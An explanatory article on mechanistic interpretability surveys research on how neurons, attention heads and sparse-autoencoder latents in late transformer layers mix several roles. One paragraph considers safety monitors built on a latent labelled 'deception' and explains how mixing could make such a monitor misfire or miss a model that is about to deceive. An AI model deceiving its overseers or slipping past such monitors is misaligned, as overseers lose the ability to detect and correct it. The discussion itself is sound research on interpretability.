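# Feature mixing in late transformer layers and methods to disentangle it

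## What does it mean for a feature to mix several roles?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a long series of arithmetic steps to compute a probability for every token that could follow. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms that result from it (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Mechanistic interpretability studies those mechanisms. Researchers usually break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and then test the description.

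That procedure is simplest when each part does one thing. In feature mixing, one component of a model, or one property that the model represents, has several roles in the computation. The late layers, roughly the last third of a model, are a natural place to look for mixing, because somewhere in them the model has to turn information about the text so far into a choice of next token. To measure whether they mix more than earlier layers, we need to define a model's parts and what "several roles" means.

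### How a transformer computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long. The name for this vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers exchange information through it. The stream starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token alone. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. If h is the stream before a layer, the layer does this:

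h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

The equations leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that changes little in the argument. Since each layer only adds to the stream, the final stream equals the embedding plus everything the layers added. Information stays in the stream until a later component cancels it by adding its negative.

Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. An attention layer contains many heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. The comparison produces weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that we can separate which positions the head draws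 on from what it carries over from them.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself. It consists of neurons, and each neuron has two vectors. With the first, r, it reads from the stream; the second, w, is what it adds:

a = σ(r · h′ + b)

contribution to the stream = a × w

Here b is a constant, σ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero), and a is the neuron's activation. A neuron "fires" when its activation is large. The vector w is fixed after training, so this kind of MLP neuron can only change how much of w it adds. Llama 3 and many other recent models use a gated variant, in which the activation is the product of two readings and can be negative. When it is negative, the neuron subtracts a multiple of w.

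The unembedding, which follows the last layer, is a matrix with one vector u for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is u · h_final, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final stream is a sum, a single neuron directly contributes a × (u · w) to a token's score. A neuron whose w points the same way as the vector for "Paris" raises the score of "Paris" whenever it fires. It may also act indirectly, if later layers use what it added.

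### Units, features and two ways to intervene

Neurons and attention heads are units, the components of a model that researchers can try to interpret. A feature is a property of the text, or of the coming output, that the model represents, such as "this passage is in French" or "the next word is a plural noun". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. This structure is usually a direction, φ, and the dot product φ · h measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation vector h.

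Directions matter because the individual entries of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or adds to it, would not change the model's behavior. Neurons are different because the function σ acts on each of them separately. This gives some reason to hope that a single neuron might correspond to a single feature, but does not guarantee it.

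Two kinds of experiment are commonly used to test the causal half of the definition. In ablation, researchers switch a unit off, often by setting its activation to zero, and compare the model's predictions before and after. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. By searching millions of passages, they had found six neurons that mattered after the article "an", one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. When they set all six to zero on 8,000 passages ending in "an", the probability of the model's first choice of next token shifted by 0.42 on average, a large change given an average starting value of 0.57. Switching off six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. With the passage "Diagnostic services play an", the model's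 first choice changed from "essential" to "crucial", so the model had lost its preference for words that begin with a vowel.

In the same experiment, removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage because the others made up for it. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a unit has no role.

In steering, by contrast, the researcher adds a direction φ to the activations h, or amplifies one already there, and observes the output. The activations become h + αφ, where α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in the residual stream that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request. They caution that successful steering does not make this direction the only, or the whole, representation of refusal. Steering tests the effect of adding a direction, which does not necessarily show when the model would activate it on its own.

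### Three kinds of mixing

Papers on this subject use "mixed" and "polysemantic" for several situations that call for different evidence. It helps to separate three of them.

(a) A unit has mixed triggers when it fires on unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

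(b) A unit both records something about the input and makes a particular output more likely. Together, the six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B detect that the last word was "an" and make words that begin with a vowel more likely.

(c) A unit's role can change with the task or context. A hypothetical example is a neuron that helps close brackets in program code and helps choose between "is" and "are" in English prose.

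"Polysemantic" usually refers to kind (a), and a unit with a single trigger is called monosemantic. The survey by Barez and colleagues uses a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it activates strongly for two distinct concepts and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour with respect to both. The most common evidence for polysemanticity, a list of the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly, does not meet that standard by itself. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers have found polysemantic attention heads as well.

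Kind (b) is interesting when what a feature detects and what it does need different descriptions. Every MLP neuron has one vector for reading and another for adding, so detecting something and then doing something doesn't distinguish one neuron from another. But one group of neurons fires after the word *an* and raises the probability of words that begin with a vowel, and either description alone explains only half of its role. A researcher who named the group after its input might expect steering with it to produce the word "an", when it affects the word that follows.

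Kind (c) is harder to define because an MLP neuron adds the same vector in every context, so any change in its role has to come from its surroundings. Later layers may use the vector in one context but not in another, or a small increase in a token's logit may change the top prediction in one passage but not in the next. An attention head's output can vary more, since it depends on information from other positions.

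*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) studied a model of program code with 24 layers and 147,456 neurons. It compared the neurons that carry the keyword "for" when it opens a loop with those that carry it inside a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. The two sets had an overlap of about 0.25, compared with 0.05 expected by chance and a ceiling of 0.87. When the role stayed the same and the token differed, the overlap was about 0.5. So the model largely uses different neurons for the keyword's two roles, but a sizeable minority are used for both, and the neurons in both sets tend to carry many other constructs too. The shared neurons are candidates for kind (c), but a neuron that carries two constructs could be doing the same thing for each.

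### How the three come apart

A neuron may fire on unrelated pieces of text yet always promote the same word, such as "John". Such a neuron mixes many roles when classified by its inputs but has only one when classified by its output.

Shilov and colleagues found something close to this near the end of Llama-3.1-8B. Two neurons in layer 29 of 32 consistently lower the probability of the token "fraction". After the words "we could conceivably give", the model assigned "fractions" a probability of 0.21, and turning the two neurons off raised it to 0.74. The passage is not about arithmetic. Someone looking for a common topic in the texts where such neurons act could easily classify them as kind (a), but their effect hardly varies, which counts against kind (c).

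Whether a feature mixes roles sometimes depends on how broadly its role is described. Shilov and colleagues also discuss earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same 32-layer model that carry out base-10 addition. The model uses these neurons for sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. The topics are unrelated, but the operation is the same, since finding the month five months after March requires addition. Reuse across tasks therefore doesn't prove kind (c); one also has to check whether the neurons' job changes with the task.

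The reverse combination is possible in principle. A unit might respond only to the word "bank" in its financial sense, while later layers use its output for grammar in one passage and for recalling a fact in another. The texts that activate it most strongly would look consistent and would not reveal that its output has two uses. Because evidence about a unit's inputs does not establish its effects, a low score for one kind of mixing does not imply a low score for the others.

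### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

The most influential explanation for kind (a) is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. When there are more directions than neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so a single neuron takes part in several. Superposition is thus a proposed cause of the polysemanticity observed in a unit. Barez and colleagues state that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a 2026 essay in which Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and denies that superposition caused the mixing in the early examples.

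If the hypothesis holds, the remedy is to look for the directions instead of the neurons. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, small network that takes a vector of activations x from the model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a large dictionary. It has two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x′ = W_dec z + c

The first step, the encoder, turns x into a longer list of numbers z. Each entry of z is a latent, and ReLU sets to zero every entry that would otherwise be negative. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each active latent by its own direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds the results to give x′, an approximation of x. The vectors b and c are constants that the SAE learns along with the two matrices. Training adjusts all of them to make this quantity small:

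loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The squared term measures the SAE's reconstruction error. The other term is a penalty that grows as the latents become more active, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct x accurately without separating the features mixed in it. With a large λ, few latents are active at once, but the reconstruction is worse. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a model with a single layer of 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and examined a 4,096-latent dictionary in detail.

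The hope is that each latent will match one of the model's own features, but the equations do not guarantee it. The terms "latent" and "feature" therefore need to stay separate, and Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for the dictionary entry for much the same reason. The loss also contains no term for the model's next token. It rewards latents that describe activations economically, which bears on kind (a), but it does not require what activates a latent to agree with what the latent does to the output.

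Researchers therefore describe latents in two ways, which *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls input-based and output-based. An input-based description states what the passages that activate the latent most strongly have in common. An output-based description lists the tokens that score highest when the latent's direction is multiplied by the unembedding vectors. The two descriptions agree for one latent in the survey, which is active on a passage about starch and cooking and whose highest-scoring tokens include "food", "Food" and "Foods". A latent like this has both halves of kind (b), but one label covers them, and two are needed only when the descriptions disagree.

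### Why one name for several jobs causes trouble

According to Bricken and colleagues, a useful decomposition must let us say when each feature is active and what its downstream effects are, and these two descriptions must be consistent. The features must also explain a significant portion of what the layer does. The researchers argue that we could then monitor a network for a particular feature, or change the network's behaviour predictably by turning features up or down. These criteria and uses all assume that a feature's name describes a single role.

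Many labels describe a latent based on the passages that activate it most. If the latent has another trigger that appears only at weaker activations or was rare in the sample, the label leaves it out. If the latent's effect differs from its trigger, the label may describe the input accurately but still mislead anyone trying to explain the output.

Steering along a feature's direction changes everything that direction affects, including effects the feature's label doesn't describe. Suppose an engineer amplifies a latent labeled "formal tone" that also helps the model close quotation marks. The text may become more formal, but its punctuation may also go wrong, which the engineer could not have predicted from the label.

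The stakes can be higher for monitoring, since Sharkey and colleagues list watching AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition among the field's main goals. An alarm might, for example, depend on a latent that someone has labelled "deception". With mixing of kind (a), the alarm might also go off on chess notation, and the operators would learn to ignore it. With kind (b), it could be unclear whether the alarm means that a user has written about deception or that the model is about to deceive. Kind (c) is the most awkward for a monitor, because the latent could track deception reliably in the designers' tests but have a different role in later conversations. Barez and colleagues make a related point about probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations. When a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers need a targeted intervention to find out whether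 the detection is a false alarm.

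## What do the late layers of a language model do?

The residual stream encodes little more than the current token after a model's first layer, and it determines the probability of every possible next token after the last. Researchers study what happens in between by converting the stream after each layer into a ranked list of tokens and observing how the list changes with depth.

### Reading the stream layer by layer

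The oldest of these tools, the logit lens, dates from 2020. Let h_ℓ be the stream after layer ℓ. Every later layer only adds to it, so the model's final logits are

logits = W_U · norm(h_ℓ + everything the later layers add)

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the normalisation step just before it. The logit lens leaves out the later additions:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

This gives the prediction the model would make if it ended at layer ℓ. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one, but the method works poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the method consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too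 little. This bias was 4 to 5 bits at most of the model's 32 layers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for two identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of one family that differ greatly in size, are only 0.0068 bits apart.

The logit lens ignores whatever the later layers add on average, and it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. The tuned lens corrects for both:

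TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The vector b_ℓ approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix A_ℓ maps the directions used at layer ℓ to those used at the last layer. Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained one matrix and one vector per layer so that the prediction read from that layer matched the final prediction as closely as possible. This greatly reduced the bias. They also found that ablating the directions on which the tuned lens relied most tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

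The training target has a drawback. A lens trained to match the final prediction can exploit anything in the stream that correlates with that prediction, including clues the model has not yet used. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that on problems with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures cause and effect. A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. In this case it records how much each entry of the final stream at position t′ changes when one slightly changes each entry of the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The researchers averaged it over a thousand prompts, over all positions t, and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

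J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

JLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. J_ℓ therefore plays the same translating role as A_ℓ in the tuned lens, but requires no training on the model's predictions. Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens can also detect a concept that the model may express several tokens later. However, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and averaging over contexts hides effects specific to one context. The J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers, so the choice between them matters more in the middle layers.

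### Where the last layers begin

In one experiment with the J-lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They read the stream at the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". The top tokens included "arithmetic" and "math" at first, then "nine" in later layers, then "seven". In the final layers the reading switched to "edly", the next piece of the word.

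*Verbalizable Representations* uses many such readings to divide Sonnet 4.5 into three bands. It samples 25 evenly spaced layers and gives depth as a percentage of the model. The readings are mostly noise up to about 38 percent. From about 38 to 92 percent, they show abstract content that is neither a repeat of the input nor the next token. The researchers call this band the workspace, after a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. They call the layers after 92 percent "motor" layers because the readings there follow the output the model is about to produce. Most of the last third of the model therefore still carries intermediate results, and only the final few layers deal mainly with the next token.

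Several statistics change together near 92 percent depth. The share of positions where the lens's top tokens include the model's actual prediction rises slowly through the workspace and then steeply. The top token often stays the same from one position to the next in the workspace, but in the motor layers the rate at which this happens falls towards chance. In the workspace, the MLPs amplify the J-lens directions about ten times as much as random directions, and this ratio is much smaller in the final layers.

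This result follows partly from the method. At the end of the model no layers remain to alter the stream, so J_ℓ approaches the identity matrix and the lens has to show the next-token prediction. The definition does not determine how late or how abruptly the switch happens, so both are still informative. A separate test, which did not use the lens, blended the embeddings of two country names and measured the layer at which the activations settled on one of them. Its result supports the boundary at 38 percent but is not evidence for or against the one at 92 percent. A combination of J-lens directions also accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations, and the other information in the stream could change at different layers.

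### The earlier four-stage account

Two years before the J-lens, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, proposed dividing the layers according to how damage to them affects the model's predictions. They took four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, and either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers. They then compared the predictions with those of the intact model on text from a corpus of one million tokens. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy, except that deleting the first layer ruined the predictions, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

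Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

1. Detokenization: the early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the model builds up features of the text, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the halfway point, many neurons jointly turn those features into candidate next tokens.
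4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features that are no longer needed and adjust the final probabilities.

For the last two stages, they counted the neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular tokens in 11 models, including some from Microsoft's Phi family. Neurons that raise it appear around the midpoint, are most common at about 85 percent of the depth, and then become rarer. Neurons that lower it are most common in the final layers. To test whether neurons act as an ensemble, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activations whether the next token would be "ing". Classifiers that used a group of neurons beat any that used only one, and sometimes beat the model's own prediction.

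The researchers warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. Their third stage starts long before the motor layers of Sonnet 4.5. The models and instruments differ, but the two accounts are compatible, since a prediction can take shape in layers that still hold intermediate results. A unit in the last third of the layers could therefore help form the prediction and also help hold intermediate results, though the overlap does not show that any unit does both.

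### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

The neuron counts rest on a 2022 argument by Geva and colleagues that MLP layers build predictions by "promoting concepts in the vocabulary space". Multiplying a neuron's output vector w by the unembedding shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, applied this test to every neuron in five 24-layer GPT2-medium models, each trained from a different random starting point.

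The shape of a neuron's effects across the whole vocabulary shows what kind of neuron it is:

| Type | Shape of the effects on the vocabulary | Example in GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | A few large positive effects, the rest near zero | Raises the logits of years from 1700 to 2050 |
| Suppression neuron | A few large negative effects, the rest near zero | Lowers the logits of tokens with an opening parenthesis |
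| Partition neuron | Broad effects that divide the vocabulary in two | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that do not |

The researchers sorted neurons automatically using kurtosis, which measures how concentrated a neuron's effects are in a few extreme values, and skew, which measures which side those values lie on. In all five copies, prediction neurons became more common after roughly the halfway point, until suppression neurons abruptly took over at the very end. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, which alone might have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the analysis on five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same. Based on this evidence, they amended Geva's claim to say that late MLP layers both promote and suppress.

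The suppression neurons also show that what activates a neuron is a poor guide to its effect. A neuron that lowers the probability of years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and so temper the prediction neurons that raise the probability of years. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate the neuron would probably conclude that it predicts years. This is mixing of kind (b), in which a unit's input and output need different descriptions. But the neuron's direct effect on the vocabulary is narrow and easy to describe, which makes it a weak candidate for kind (c), a role that changes with context.

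### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some late neurons have hardly any direct effect on the logits. In GPT2-medium, neuron 945 of layer 23, the last of 24, has the 15th-longest weight vectors in the model, yet its output vector promotes no particular tokens. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably helps reduce the loss. Gurnee and colleagues found that forcing its activation higher made the model's predictions less certain but barely changed the ranking of the correct next token. They named it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, and it is low when one token has nearly all the probability.

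Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these neurons act. The explanation depends on the final layer normalisation, which in its basic form is

norm(h) = (h − mean(h)) / √(Var(h) + ε)

where mean(h) and Var(h) are the mean and variance of the entries of h, and ε is a tiny constant. The effect then arises in five steps:

1. The neuron fires and adds a × w to the stream. Its vector w is long but almost perpendicular to every token's vector u, so its direct contribution a × (u · w) is close to zero for each token.
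2. The addition makes the stream longer, which raises its variance.
3. The normalisation divides the whole stream by this larger spread, including the part that carries the prediction.
4. All the logits shrink by nearly the same factor.
5. The softmax turns the smaller logits into a flatter distribution, with the tokens in almost the same order.

Suppose only two tokens were possible, with logits of 4 and 2. Their probabilities would be 88 and 12 percent. If the normalisation halved the logits to 2 and 1, the probabilities would be 73 and 27 percent, and the first token would still be more likely.

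The second half of step 1 is surprising, because GPT-2 Small has only 768 dimensions to score 50,257 tokens, and one would expect training to use them all. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding barely uses about a dozen directions, which they call an effective null space, and that the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into it. To test the mechanism, they fixed each neuron's activation at its average, first letting the normalisation adjust and then holding its divisor constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, holding the divisor constant made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect of fixing the activation, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including the 32-layer LLaMA2 7B.

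One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, acts as a hedge. It slightly worsens correct predictions but limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. The researchers also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which makes the next token easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activity at its average from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. Attention heads in layers 5 and 6 that detect repetition drive part of the neuron's activity. The neuron can therefore respond to repeated text on any subject, and its effect on confidence doesn't depend on the subject.

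Token-frequency neurons adjust confidence more directly, by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. When a model is uncertain, its predictions tend to resemble these frequencies. In Pythia 410M, neuron 417 in the last layer (layer 23, counting from 0) moves the output towards the training frequencies as it becomes more active. Oddly, it does so by suppressing common tokens, which suggests that the model otherwise overpredicts them.

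Both types would be easy to misclassify. A list of top tokens shows almost nothing about an entropy neuron, because the usual calculation of direct effects leaves out the normalisation through which the neuron acts. An entropy neuron with varied triggers is an example of kind (a) but not necessarily of kind (c).

### How much do late layers contribute to later tokens?

A neuron in the last layer can affect only the prediction at its own position, since no attention layer remains to carry its output elsewhere. Slightly earlier layers could still compute information that later tokens use. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether they do, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They skipped one layer at earlier positions in a text and measured the change at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no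 effect on later tokens, apart from some special layers at the very top. However, layers in the second half mattered as much as earlier ones for the prediction at the current position.

Other measurements change at about the same depth. Near the middle of the model, each layer's addition becomes much smaller relative to the residual stream, then grows again in the last few layers. Many layers before the midpoint add vectors that partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later layers tend to reinforce it. The logit lens's output also begins to approach the final prediction. The logit lens is biased, so it would be weak evidence alone, but the other measurements do not depend on it. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the model mostly refines the current prediction in small, largely independent steps.

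Their main results come from ten maths problems, and for each pair of layers they report the largest effect anywhere in the text. Lad and colleagues averaged effects over general text and found that deleting a layer usually did modest damage. Earlier studies had found maths unusually sensitive to removing layers, so the two results do not directly conflict.

The J-lens picks up content relevant to later tokens until about 92 percent of the depth. This also appears to conflict with the finding, but both may hold because skipping a layer removes only what that layer adds. Information that earlier layers wrote stays in the stream, where later attention heads can still read it, so a late layer may carry intermediate results to which it has contributed very little. The attention heads that *Verbalizable Representations* identifies as the main relays of such content are concentrated in the first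 half of the workspace, which fits this reading.

### SAE latents that are almost always on

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show a similar turn towards the output. Their training penalises latents for being active, but many SAEs still have some dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied these latents in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, numbered 0 to 25. To test first whether dense latents were artefacts of training, they removed the directions that these latents span from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what was left. Few dense latents formed. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations.

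Dense latents track different things at different depths. Before layer 10, many follow a token's position within its sentence or paragraph. The share of dense latents stays roughly constant from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers, where many relate to the output. The researchers found 21 dense latents at layer 25 that promote or suppress tokens with a particular first letter. One promotes tokens that begin with "r" and is active on 16 percent of all tokens. These "alphabet latents" make up a fifth of the dense latents at that layer and are dense only there.

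Another 40 percent of the dense latents at layer 25 align with directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Ablating some of them changes the entropy of the output, and the change shrinks when the researchers hold the normalisation's divisor fixed, as it does for entropy neurons. These latents' activity on individual tokens is hard to interpret, and the tokens they appear to promote are mostly rare fragments, so without the link to confidence they might look like badly mixed latents.

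The best candidates for kind (c) in this study come from the middle of the model. Some dense latents form pairs that point in opposite directions, and the two latents in a pair mark different topics in different texts. One pair at layer 12 distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with either latent moved the continuation towards the topic it had marked in that passage. A language model judge could almost always match the result to one of the two topics when given examples from the same passage, with only 4 percent of cases unclear. When it was given examples from other passages instead, 71 percent were unclear. The latents may represent whichever topic is active, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a constant meaning too abstract to recognise. The study explains fewer than half of all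 dense latents, and some of the rest may be noisy blends of sparser features.

### Similar activations, different predictions

If late layers specialise in the output, two activations could become more similar while the predictions they support diverge. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) found this pattern with words such as "bank" and "mouse" in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They placed each word in two sentences that used different senses of it. At every layer, they measured the cosine distance between the word's two activations, which is zero when the vectors point the same way. They also used the logit lens to compare the two next-token distributions.

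| Model and its layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12) | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The figures are distances for words with unrelated senses, given as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. "Late" covers layers 9 to 11, 17 to 27 and 49 to 63 respectively. In all three models, the activations were furthest apart in the middle layers and then partly converged, while the predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers. The exceptions to the convergence were in Qwen, where the distance rose again in the last layer, and in GPT-2, where the distance between the two sets of logits never fell.

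Scott and colleagues then moved the activation of the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time. In a late layer, about 95 percent of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the sentence the activation came from. In early layers, the figure was 23 to 34 percent for words with unrelated senses. The late activations still carry the difference between the senses, but a high figure near the end is almost guaranteed because little computation remains between the moved activation and the prediction.

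It is less certain that the difference reflects word sense. In one example sentence, "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before "river", so its activation at "bank" cannot reflect that clue. In a control in Llama, reordering a sentence's words produced much smaller distances, about 0.2 in the middle and late layers. However, the reordered sentences used the same words, so differences in the preceding text could still account for some of the separation. The growth in divergence may also come partly from the logit lens, which is less reliable in earlier layers.

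These doubts are more about what causes the difference than whether the mismatch exists. Late activations can be closer together than middle-layer activations and still lead to very different next-token predictions, so cosine similarity is a poor test of whether a late feature has the same role in two contexts.

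## Is mixing greater in late layers than in earlier ones?

The available measurements do not show that late layers mix roles more than earlier ones. For kind (a), in which a unit fires on unrelated inputs, the most direct evidence suggests that mixing is greater in early layers. For kind (b), in which a unit's trigger and effect need different descriptions, and kind (c), in which its role changes with context, there are examples from late layers but no systematic comparison across depth. So far, the idea that late layers are the most mixed is inferred from their function of turning information about the text into a prediction.

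### Neurons that fire on unrelated inputs

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) looked for kind (a) in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its method, sparse probing, trains a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from the activations of only k neurons, with k between 1 and 256. If a single neuron is enough, that neuron may represent only that property.

The researchers probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", that mean something different from their parts. Many individual neurons each seemed to detect one compound almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in layer 1 (counting from 0) of the smallest model, which has 6 layers, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The model can still recognise a phrase by combining several such neurons. Three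 neurons in one layer all fired on "social security" but otherwise had different triggers, so their summed activation separated the phrase almost perfectly from all other combinations of tokens.

The researchers used an indirect sign of superposition to compare layers. A neuron that represents many features constantly receives weak, partial matches. A large negative value of its constant b keeps these from activating it, and a long reading vector r lets a true match overcome b. The researchers multiplied the length of r by b for every neuron and found this pattern far stronger in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest. Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so two phrase features are rarely active at the same token. The measure depends on an idealised account of how superposition works, so it is weaker evidence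 than counting each neuron's triggers would be.

Most of the neurons that seemed monosemantic were in the middle layers. They respond to a whole context, such as French text or a particular programming language. Neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers, fires on the keyword "return" only in Go code. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. The researchers caution that such neurons could have other triggers too rare to show up in a sample.

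Sparse probing can also make a property look superposed when it is only composite. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for "living", "female" and "soccer player". A probe would then do badly with one neuron and well with all three, as it would under superposition.

### Attention heads with several tasks

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, estimated that at least 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small are polysemantic. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads. For each layer, they joined the outputs of the 12 heads into one long vector and trained an SAE on it. Each latent's direction then consists of 12 slices, d₁ to d₁₂, one per head, and the researchers measured how much of the latent belongs to head k by the relative length of its slice:

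share of head k = ‖d_k‖ / (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

For each head, they took the ten latents with the largest share and judged by inspection whether these were related. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so about 90 percent of the heads appear to do at least two different things.

This criterion is strict because one unrelated latent in ten disqualifies a head. It also depends on how broadly the person judging defines a task, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed patterns connecting some of the latents. They therefore tested one late head, number 2 in layer 10 (the second-to-last layer), without using SAEs. Its latents suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes the random-looking strings at the end of web addresses. Ablating this head increased loss on both tasks more than ablating any other head in layer 10, which makes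 it a good candidate for kind (c).

The 90 percent figure covers the whole model, so it doesn't show a trend with depth. In the same study, the researchers examined 30 latents per layer and could interpret about 89 percent of them in layers 0 to 3, 81 percent in layers 4 to 7 and 70 percent in layers 8 to 11. This fits the idea that late layers are more mixed, but a latent can also be hard to interpret because it has a single role that is difficult to recognise, as with the late neurons that adjust confidence, or because the SAE learned a poor decomposition.

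### Why more active latents need not mean more mixing

Another possible sign of late mixing is a rise in L0, the average number of latents active on a token. In one public set of SAEs for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, each with about 25,000 latents, L0 rises from about 13 at the first of the 12 layers to about 60 at the last. On one test sentence, it rises from 13 to 112.

However, L0 counts active latents, while mixing concerns how many roles each latent has. Replacing a single latent for "French legal text" with separate latents for "French" and "legal" raises L0 but reduces mixing. The residual stream also accumulates what every layer adds, so describing it accurately probably requires more latents near the end.

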